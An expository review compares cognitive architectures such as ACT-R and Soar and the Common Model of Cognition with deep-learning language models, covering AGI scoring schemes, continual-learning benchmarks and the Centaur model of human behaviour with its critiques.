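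In a 2009 review of the field, Pat Langley, Laird and Seth Rogers focused on what an architecture enables a system to do, such as recognise things, make decisions, predict, plan, communicate and learn, rather than on how well it fits experiments. They also suggested measuring the work needed to get an architecture to do a new task, which is a practical version of Young's idea. An architecture could score very well on all these criteria without ever making the mistakes humans make.

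Alexei Samsonovich's 2010 catalogue lists the kinds of memory, forms of learning and other features of 26 architectures in a table, using descriptions their developers supplied. As Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out, the table helped researchers from separate communities translate each other's terms, but it is hard to use for comparing the systems. A tick for "attention", for example, may mean different things for two architectures.

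Researchers are still looking for a common measure. According to *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the field lacks a formal way to state how candidate architectures for general intelligence differ. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) compares cognitive architectures with generative neural networks on broad qualities such as fidelity, usability and comprehensiveness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents a framework for testing current AI systems on a list of human cognitive abilities.

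The simplest comparison would be to run several architectures on the same task and check them against the same people, as in the Dynamic Stocks and Flows challenge, but this is rare. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found very little overlap between the psychological experiments that researchers had reproduced in different architectures. The Tower of Hanoi, with its close relative the Tower of London, was the only task that a handful of architectures had in common, and the modellers hadn't used the same human data.

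### How many architectures there are

Kotseruba and Tsotsos's estimate of about three hundred architectures is rough because nobody has a complete list. They collected the names of 195 from 17 sources, including earlier surveys and online catalogues. A few, such as ACT-R, Soar, CLARION, EPIC and LIDA, appeared in most of the sources. Most of the others had only brief entries in online catalogues.

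Kotseruba and Tsotsos then narrowed the list to 84 architectures. Each had to have a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers. Its developers had to describe it as a cognitive, robotic or agent architecture, and it needed mechanisms for perception, attention, choosing actions, memory and learning. Kotseruba and Tsotsos relaxed some of these conditions for recent projects and left out large brain simulations. They seem to have applied the learning requirement loosely, since they later report that 19 of the 84 don't learn.

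They counted 49 of the 84 as active. The count is generous, because a single paper, website update or code change within the previous year was enough.

The 84 architectures had produced more than 900 projects. Over a third were psychological experiments and nearly a quarter involved robots. The others included games, language processing and models of human performance for engineers. In these projects, Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that about a third of the architectures could monitor or reason about their own thinking, and only seven showed any creativity, for example by composing music. Vision was the most common sense, but more than half of the architectures had only a simulated version of it.

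Even these figures probably overstate what the architectures can do. Kotseruba and Tsotsos often couldn't tell from the papers whether an ability belonged to the architecture or a programmer had added it for one project, so they credited the architecture with everything that any program built on it had done. For example, Rosie, a robot built on Soar, can see, but its visual system isn't part of Soar.

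The survey also shows that symbolic architectures were popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, but most architectures begun after 2000 are hybrids. Emergent designs appeared at a steady rate throughout and remain a small group. This trend depends partly on how Kotseruba and Tsotsos classified designs, because they counted any use of numbers such as activations or probabilities as non-symbolic. A system of explicit rules therefore counts as a hybrid if each rule has a learned number attached. Still, purely symbolic designs have clearly become less common.

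The few architectures that explicitly aim at general intelligence include ACT-R, Soar, LIDA, NARS, Sigma and CogPrime, the design behind OpenCog. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey, which at the time was mostly a set of techniques for practical problems, with no unified model of intelligence.

Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise on this scale. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) still puts the number of architectures at more than three hundred, and divides the field into projects that reproduce only certain aspects of cognition and projects that aim at general intelligence. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025) is a systematic review, but it covers only architectures that keep track of their own thinking.

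### The Common Model of Cognition

Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom wrote down what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma had in common rather than asking which architecture was best. They published the result in 2017 as the Standard Model of the Mind, hoping it would give the field a shared reference point, as the standard model does in physics. Researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition.

*Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) describes the model's five components and the brain areas that researchers associate with them. Perception takes in information from the world, and the motor component acts on the world. Declarative memory holds knowledge, while procedural memory holds skills and controls what happens next. Most communication between these components goes through the fifth, working memory. When someone sees a red traffic light, for example,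 perception puts a description of it into working memory. Procedural memory matches this description and selects an action, which may be to brake or to retrieve a fact from declarative memory first.

Sixteen assumptions specify how the parts work. The main ones are:

- The components work in parallel, but procedural memory selects only one action at a time, in a cycle that takes about 50 milliseconds in people.
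- Complex behaviour comes from a long series of these cycles. There is no separate component for planning.
- Both long-term memories contain symbols with numbers attached, such as activations or utilities.
- Everything in long-term memory is learnable, and learning happens in small steps as a side effect of doing things.
- Procedural learning includes at least learning from reward and combining existing steps into new ones.
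- The purpose of the whole arrangement is bounded rationality rather than perfect decisions.

The last assumption reflects Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom's choice to describe "humanlike" minds rather than every possible mind or the best possible one. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) defines humanlike minds as human minds plus any others similar enough that researchers could model them in a comparable way. A robot controlled by Soar could have a humanlike mind in this sense even if it remembered everything a person would forget, but a program that finds perfect chess moves by searching billions of positions would not.

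The model therefore includes some human limits but not others. It allows only one action at a time because all three systems do. The three designers agreed on a general outline of the mind but left open the size of working memory, the limit on which ACT-R and Soar differ most.

### Testing the model on brain scans

In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data* (2021), Stocco, Sibert and colleagues treated the Common Model as a hypothesis about the brain. They used functional MRI scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task, and matched each of the model's five components to a brain region. If the model is right, regions matched to components that communicate should influence each other directly.

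The researchers used dynamic causal modelling, which starts from a proposed wiring diagram, estimates how strongly each region drives the others, and calculates how well the diagram explains the recorded activity. They compared the Common Model's wiring with six alternatives from neuroscience. Three were hierarchies, in which information passes up and down through levels, and three were hub-and-spoke designs, in which one region exchanges information with all the others. The Common Model did far better than all six, on every task and overall.

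This is one of the few tests of an architecture across many kinds of task at once, and the large margin makes a fluke unlikely. *The Structured Mind at Rest* describes a follow-up with scans of people at rest, in which the Common Model again beat the six alternatives.

But the method can only find the best of the diagrams it is given. Five components allow 20 one-way connections, each present or absent, so there are 2²⁰ possible diagrams, or just over a million, and Stocco and colleagues tested seven of them. *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data* raises this problem and reanalyses the same scans with a method that doesn't need a diagram in advance. It checks whether one region's past activity helps to predict another region's activity better than that region's own past does alone. This is a fairer search, although one region can help to predict another without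 causing its activity, for instance if a third region drives both.

The scans also test only a small part of the model. They can show which regions influence each other, but not whether procedural memory consists of rules or whether working memory contains symbols. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow over several seconds, so it can't detect a 50-millisecond cycle. A neural network with the same five parts and the same connections would have passed the test just as easily. Stocco and colleagues conclude that principles useful for artificial intelligence also underlie human brain function, which is more than the scans show. All three of the Common Model's designers co-authored the test.

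The test will get harder to run as the model grows. According to *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods*, dynamic causal modelling won't work with many more components. Other methods can handle larger networks, but researchers would still need a way to compare candidate structures.

### How much the agreement proves

Soar, ACT-R and Sigma are closely related, so some of what they have in common could come from their shared history. Rosenbloom helped to build both Soar and Sigma, while ACT-R and Soar come from the same university and share production rules and activation formulas. Their similarities are therefore weaker evidence that their designers are on the right track than agreement between independent researchers would be.

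Designers with other starting points disagree with parts of the model. EPIC has no central bottleneck, so it conflicts with the rule that the mind selects one action at a time. Spaun has no separate symbolic level, because its concepts are patterns of activity across simulated neurons. Kotseruba and Tsotsos surveyed the whole field and found persistent disagreement about goals, structure and operation. They also note that after about thirty years of debate, nobody knows whether symbols, networks or a mixture best describes human thought. In the model's favor, ACT-R and Soar began with different aims, and Soar's developers gave up their preference for a single learning mechanism after finding they needed more. The agreement between the two systems carries more weight where they converged for practical reasons like this.

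The other common objection is that the model leaves out too much. The 2017 version didn't cover emotion, mental imagery, social understanding or thinking about one's own thinking, and it didn't separate memory for facts from memory for events. These gaps exist because the designers included only what they agreed was necessary. As a result, the model isn't yet complete enough for anyone to build an agent from it without making many further decisions.

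In *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024), Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues argue that any complete model of a humanlike mind has to include emotion. They would add one component for emotion and another for assessing the mind's own state, and link both to nearly everything else in the model. There is no consensus yet on this or the other proposed extensions.

In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala (2026) proposes making the existing model more exact by applying the mathematical methods that engineers use to prove properties of software. Researchers could then check whether a model built on the Common Model's assumptions can ever reach a given state, such as selecting an action that its rules forbid. This would show whether the model does what its designer intended, but finding out whether people do the same would still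 require human data.

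## Deep learning's different route to general intelligence

The designer of a cognitive architecture decides in advance which memories and processes a mind needs, while developers of deep-learning systems leave most of that to training. The most capable AI systems of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came from deep learning.

### A learner, an objective and data

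In deep learning, developers train neural networks that have many layers of simple units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. They choose a general-purpose network, a large body of data, and an objective, which is a number that measures how badly the network is doing. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how each connection contributed to that number, and training changes every connection slightly to reduce it. This happens a huge number of times. If the results aren't good enough, developers usually use a larger network, more data and more computing power.

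A large language model starts by learning to predict the next piece of text. If it gives the correct next word a probability of p, its error is

error = −ln(p)

Suppose a training text reads "B is already on C, so the last step is to put A on", and the next word is "B". A network that gives "B" a probability of 0.2 has an error of 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the error falls to 0.51. Nobody tells the network what a block is, but a network that tracks where the blocks are will predict sentences like this better than one that doesn't. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly.

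Developers judge deep learning models by their performance. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its ability to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this standard, a human limit is a defect or irrelevant. A model that forgot facts at ACT-R's rate would be a worse product. Developers have worked hard to increase the amount of text a model can process at once, its closest equivalent to working memory.

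Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking the way people do. A system can have either without the other. ACT-R's developers mainly want human-like models, while deep-learning companies mainly want systems that are human-level or better.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building ideas about the mind into AI comes from Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews the history of four fields. In chess, most researchers tried to use people's understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go went the same way 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained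 knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that searched for edges and other features chosen by researchers.

Sutton sees a recurring pattern in AI research. Building in knowledge helps in the short term, then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a method that can use far more computing power. Researchers tend to work as though computing power were fixed. But if its cost halved every two years, the same budget would buy about 1,000 times as much after 20 years, and a method that couldn't use the extra would fall behind. Sutton concludes that designs based on "how we think we think" fail in the long run, and that designers should build in only general methods, above all search and learning.

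TacAir-Soar, with its thousands of handwritten rules, is close to a perfect example of what Sutton warns against. But Soar itself contains no task knowledge, and it can both search, in its substates, and learn. However, chunking only summarises reasoning the agent has already done, so a computer 1,000 times faster would mostly produce the same rules sooner. Developers of neural networks have turned extra computing power and data into abilities that nobody programmed.

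Sutton chose the histories he uses as evidence, and even the winning methods contain some human design. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image. This builds in a very general assumption about images, so the dispute is partly about how much to build in. The lesson also doesn't apply to people who want to explain the mind. Chess researchers complained that people didn't play by brute-force search, which would have been a good objection to a theory of human chess but was a poor one to a chess program.

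### The case for building more in

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues that people learn by building models of the world that explain what they see, whereas most neural networks of the time learned patterns that predict it. Someone who sees a cup fall off a table knows why it fell and can say whether a raised edge would have stopped it.

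Lake and colleagues want machines to have several of the things that make this possible: infants' basic grasp of physics and psychology, such as that objects are solid and that people have goals; the ability to build new concepts out of familiar parts; and the ability to use earlier learning to learn faster.

Their strongest evidence is how little experience people need. One network trained for about 924 hours on the Atari game Frostbite, while the professional player it was compared with practised for about two. People bring a lot of knowledge to a new game. A child watching an expert play assumes that the character is trying to get something, and works out from this which objects are good and which are bad.

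Lake and colleagues expected future networks to have these abilities, either by design or through learning. They also said that their article has little bearing on AI that isn't meant to resemble people, so it is a narrower reply to Sutton than it may seem. Learning the way humans do is much better when experience is scarce, but it matters less when a developer can collect trillions of words.

In 2016, "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" could still list understanding language and recognising speech among the things people did better than machines, and it described common sense and general-purpose reasoning as hard to understand computationally. Neural networks have since become very good at all four, mostly without the built-in ingredients. This is strong evidence for Sutton's view of what improves performance, but it doesn't show that the networks learn as people do.

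### The same tower by both routes

A problem in the Soar manual, stacking three blocks from a table into a tower with A on B and B on C, shows how the two approaches differ. Soar's designers supplied the decision cycle and the automatic response to an impasse. A programmer writes rules for which moves are possible and what each one does. If the agent has to plan, it can learn a new rule that prefers moving B onto C first.

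Someone can give the same problem to a language model just by describing it in ordinary English. Whatever structure the model uses to solve it came from training on other texts and problems. The model may write out reasoning before it answers, but its connections don't change, so it doesn't learn from the problem the way Soar does.

Both the Soar agent and the language model succeed if they build the tower. A psychologist modelling people would also want their model to take as long as people do and make the same wrong moves.

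Suppose the first move puts A onto B and has to be undone later. In Soar, the programmer can trace this mistake to a missing preference that left all six moves equally good, and fix it with one rule. In a psychological model, the mistake may count as a success if people make it about as often. The developers of a language model would treat it as a failure and respond with more or better training, which might fix the problem without anyone finding out what caused it.

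A Soar programmer can read every rule and see which ones fired, although this gets harder once the agent has learned many rules. A large neural network has billions of connections or more, and researchers can explain only parts of what those connections do. A language model's written reasoning is easy to read, but it may leave out what determined the answer.

Language models do have one advantage in testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that evaluators can test a fixed model, and that the result stays valid until the developer releases an update. A Soar agent that learns as it works could behave differently the day after its test.

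### The abilities Soar lacked

In 2018, Kotseruba and Tsotsos wrote that DeepMind's networks were not a unified model of intelligence. That was fair, because developers then usually built separate networks for playing games, recognising images and translating. A single model can now do all three. It can also do much of what Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* described in 2022 as partial or missing in Soar.

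Language was one of the partial abilities, since even Rosie can't process unrestricted English. Language models clearly have this ability. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) cite GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test and add that readers have even preferred literary texts by language models to those by human experts.

Laird gave Soar a "no" for common sense. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for it, on questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Language models learned common sense from text, without anyone encoding it. Laird left open why Soar lacks it, but this suggests that a large part of the problem is the way Soar learns.

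Reasoning about space has been harder for them. GPT-5 got no marks for visual reasoning, which includes mentally folding a flat pattern into a cube. More recent models are much better at some related tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a November 2026 results page, reports that the model scored 64.9% on a set of simulated robot tasks, up from 27.6% for the previous model, Fable 5.1.

Laird also marked Soar down because its agents don't learn new tasks from scratch. The best evidence on how well AI agents handle unfamiliar work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judged whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1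 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

No Soar agent can do anything like this range of work from ordinary instructions. Still, Fable 5.2 fails on more than half of the projects, and doing a new task is not the same as learning it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that a benchmark score mixes a system's ability with its exposure to similar material in training. This need not matter to a client, but it makes the score a less reliable predictor of how the system would handle truly unfamiliar tasks.

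### Learning that lasts

Current models are much weaker at learning after their release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a model's connections when they deploy it. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. Updating the connections during use is risky because malicious users could teach the model bad behaviour and because new learning can overwrite old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to *When Memories Get Good*, the obvious workaround is to give a frozen model a long context, good summaries and detailed documentation.

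Critics from the cognitive-architecture side predicted this problem. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, thought it "extremely unlikely" that minor improvements could turn language models into AGI, partly because the models can't learn continually in real time. Voss had a stake in the argument because his company builds a rival kind of system. Their claim that language models fundamentally lack robust reasoning now looks weak, since models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their point about learning has held up much better.

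Keeping notes helps models, but weaker models gain less. When Anthropic let Claude Fable 5 keep files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, its performance improved three times as much as that of an older model, Opus 4.8. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large's success rate on a single attempt rose from 6.4% to 10.3% when it had access to its own past experience, but its chance of succeeding four times out of four stayed at 3.1%. When it used a store of experience built by a Claude Sonnet model instead, its single-attempt rate was 28.9%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in writing useful notes, not in reading them.

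The most demanding test so far is probably *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), developed by more than 50 experts. It gives agents professional tasks with five levels each. Agents must pass each level to unlock the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best of 17 combinations of model and supporting software cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five on 23.3% of the tasks. When agents could see feedback on a failure and revise their work once, completion rose by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

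Counting locked levels as failures makes the best system look worse than it is. An agent that passed 75% of the levels it reached would clear about 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the tasks, which is close to the actual result. But an agent that learned well from the early levels should do better than this, unless the later ones are much harder.

Whether a model needs to change its connections depends on what it has to learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares how well several methods handle new subjects, outdated facts and accumulating experience. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward signal. Compressing the context saved computation but did little to help models learn new tasks.

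Soar doesn't have this problem in the same form. It can use a new chunk immediately, and learning the chunk doesn't overwrite anything else. This is one of the few things an architecture from the 1980s does that the leading models still don't. However, Soar can only learn this way from reasoning it can already do.

Language models also need far more data than people. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2024, tens of thousands of times the few hundred million words a person has probably heard and read by age 20. The comparison is rough, since people also learn from sight, touch and action, and evolution gave them a head start. Once trained, however, a language model can use a made-up word correctly after seeing it defined once in its instructions. Models are inefficient mainly in their original training and in making new knowledge permanent.

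### General intelligence as a list of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of test results to see which abilities go together. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each, so a score of 100 means AGI.

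| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This definition takes its list of abilities from human psychology but leaves out human limits. To earn the memory points, a system has to remember what someone told it yesterday. A system that never forgot anything would get full marks, but ACT-R's developers would consider it a failure.

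Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness, such as using a very long context in place of lasting memory. They think this substitute is inefficient and breaks down over days or weeks of work. People use notebooks in much the same way, so if a workaround did the job, relying on it wouldn't count much against a system.

A more serious problem is that the total can hide a crippling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalise uneven scores. One way to do this is to raise each score x, as a fraction of full marks, to a power p before averaging:

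score = (average of xᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = 0.5 it gets 49%, and as p approaches 0 its score falls to 0, because it scores zero on one of the ten abilities. The right p depends on how much other strengths can make up for a missing ability. GPT-5 was useful to many people without any long-term memory, so a score of 0 is clearly too low.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes scoring AI systems separately on ten faculties instead of giving each a single total. The systems would take the same tests as a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and a system's score on each faculty would be the share of people it beats. Good tests are scarcest for learning, attention, social understanding and thinking about one's own thinking, so the scores would currently be least reliable for these faculties,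 where models may be weakest.

Chen and colleagues think AI has already reached general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's University of California article, they set out three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance and revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. They argue that leading models meet the first two. *Turing cycles*, a February 2026 reply, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to the technical term AGI. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* places current systems at "emerging" AGI, but not yet "competent", on DeepMind's earlier scale of levels.

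Much of this disagreement is about which abilities general intelligence requires. Current models fall short if lasting learning is essential, but Chen and colleagues have a strong case if good performance on a wide range of difficult tasks is enough. OpenAI's charter instead requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a success rate of 41.3% on freelance projects suggests that it doesn't yet.

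Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gap in the ten-ability score. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Storing long-term memories is worth ten points, so a system needs at least five of those points to reach 95.

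## Can a trained model imitate human errors better than a built one?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and some have picked up human reasoning errors that nobody designed into them. One is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is a bad argument, since cats also need water and are not flowers, but people often accept it. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind found the same weakness in large language models, which judged arguments more accurately when logic and common belief agreed.

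Some of these errors soon became less common. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski published tests of OpenAI's models on trick questions. A typical one is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Among the models before ChatGPT, larger ones fell for such questions more often than smaller ones, but ChatGPT mostly got them right.

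Newer models seem to be getting less like people on a much wider range of tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They gave each model a transcript up to a certain point and measured its error in predicting what the person did next, using the same formula developers use to train language models.

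Base models, which have only learned to predict text, beat the versions with further training in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Both gaps are small, but the one for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest on reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models absorb people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They tested only open models. The leading models of late 2026 have probably had at least as much of this training, so they may be even less like people.

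Some human-like errors do persist. People who describe a face in words are worse at picking it out later. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and colleagues found that a language model also recognised faces less well when told to reason step by step. The same instruction hurt performance on three of the six psychological tasks they tried. Such errors are hard to rely on because the next round of training may remove them. A researcher who wants a model to make human errors can instead train it on them directly.

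### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained on data from 160 experiments written out as plain text. The collection, called Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. For one memory task, the transcript gives the instructions (press E if this letter matches the one two steps back, and otherwise K) and then lists every letter and keypress.

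They started from Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and left all of these unchanged. Instead they added a small adapter to most of its layers. If a layer multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W, the output with an adapter is

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ and L₂ are much smaller tables, and α sets how much they count. Training changed only the adapters, which add about 100 million numbers, or 0.15%, to the model. It reduced prediction error only on the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict what people did, whether or not they were correct. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

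The researchers first tested the model on data from the 10% of participants in each experiment whom they had left out of training. For other tests, they used experiments that weren't in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
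| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur's error of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. Its lead over the cognitive models is large for a single model, because psychologists designed those 14 models for particular kinds of task. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

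The comparison was somewhat unfair to the cognitive models, however. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, whereas this comparison used one set of parameter values for everyone. Centaur can adjust to a person as it reads their earlier choices. The 14 cognitive models also included no ACT-R or Soar models.

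The tests on new experiments also vary in difficulty. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in an otherwise familiar task. In the three-option task, the cognitive model used values from a two-option task and did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10. Logical reasoning was the hardest test, because the researchers had kept all such studies out of the training data. Centaur improved on Llama there, but the researchers had no cognitive model to compare it with.

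People are slower when they find a choice harder, so the researchers also used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict response times. This gave an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the cognitive models. However, a separate regression converted the uncertainty into time, and Centaur itself does not take longer when a choice is hard.

### Outside the training conditions

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who co-wrote the earlier critique of theories that treat the mind as a near-optimal reasoner, tested Centaur's memory with colleagues. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could recall up to 256, according to Cathleen O'Grady's 2025 report in *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. With the right prompt, Centaur also gave reaction times of one millisecond.

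The digit result is particularly damaging because Centaur's training data, Psych-101, includes a digit-span experiment, yet Centaur could still repeat lists far longer than people can. It learned to predict people's answers in transcripts like those it was trained on, but it didn't acquire a limited memory. An ACT-R model would have trouble with 256 digits under any instructions, because it would forget early digits while rehearsing later ones.

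A model can also predict people's choices well but behave quite unlike them when it runs by itself. Suppose someone chooses slot machine A 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses B 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it will never switch machines when it plays by itself.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur by having it simulate players in two games. In the first, where the better machine changed halfway, some simulated players never switched, and Llama without the extra training looked more natural. However, the comparison data for this game came from a simple learning model rather than from people. The second game had human data, which showed that people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had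 found Centaur's behaviour on the same game close to people's, with an average reward of 54.1 against 52.8, but similar averages can come from different patterns of choice.

The third test was a card-sorting task that was not in Psych-101. Players have to work out a hidden rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do, and a specialised model was better at both predicting and imitating people.

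Centaur reproduces some human weaknesses by itself. In a study of economic games, people were better at predicting other people than at predicting an artificial player. Centaur showed the same pattern, predicting the human players correctly 64% of the time and the artificial ones 35% of the time.

### Shortcuts in the data

Centaur might also predict well without understanding the task. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can often guess the next keypress from the previous ones. Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised this concern in 2025. Liu and Ding then tested it in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks where Centaur had done best. When they removed everything except the list of past choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four. When they replaced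 the instructions with an order to always answer J, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four.

A person given that order would press J, so this is a flaw in a simulated participant. It is less of a flaw in a predictor, because the people in the transcripts had not received the order and had pressed other keys. Centaur was also more accurate with the full transcripts than with any of the altered ones.

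In a broader test, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained after they removed information. Across 27 experiments, 84% of the advantage remained without the instructions. When they also replaced what participants saw and the feedback participants got with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing. Past choices alone are therefore not generally enough to predict behaviour, although some of the drop may be due to the odd wording, which did not appear in the models' training data.

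Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the criticism and got no answer before publication. The closest thing to a reply is in their 2026 follow-up, where Centaur matched people better on tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). That is reasonable evidence that it learned something general, but it doesn't address the memory results.

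Model size matters more for new tasks than for familiar ones. Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their copy of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On 18 new experiments, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen beat the best model with no training on human choices.

The models also capture little about individuals. In the 2026 follow-up, giving a model a participant's age, nationality and similar details made almost no difference to its predictions. Neither of the two large datasets follows the same person from one experiment to another, so a model can't learn from them how someone's memory test results relate to their gambling. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) adapts the method to predict the same person's behavior across tasks.

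### Predicting without explaining

Bowers and his co-authors raise a more basic objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). They doubt that psychologists would learn much from Centaur even if it behaved like a person under every manipulation, because predicting behavior successfully doesn't explain it.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of the mind must rule some things out. The group includes Christian Lebiere of ACT-R, so it has a stake in cognitive architectures. No serious theory, they argue, allows memories that get easier to recall the longer they go unused, but Centaur could learn that pattern if the data contained it. If Centaur's predictions failed, nobody would know whether the cause was the data, the training method or some of its 70 billion parameters.

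Binz and colleagues agree that Centaur isn't yet a theory, and call turning it into one the next step. They give an example of how Centaur could help develop a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule predicted the choices better than the existing theories did, but Centaur still predicted them much better.

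The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur got right and the new theory got wrong. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting ratings and trusting the best experts. This reduced the theory's misfit from 181.7 to 71.7, level with Centaur's 72.5, and people can read and understand the theory. Oh and Gobet recommend using their models in the same way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour a theory could predict, at least for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

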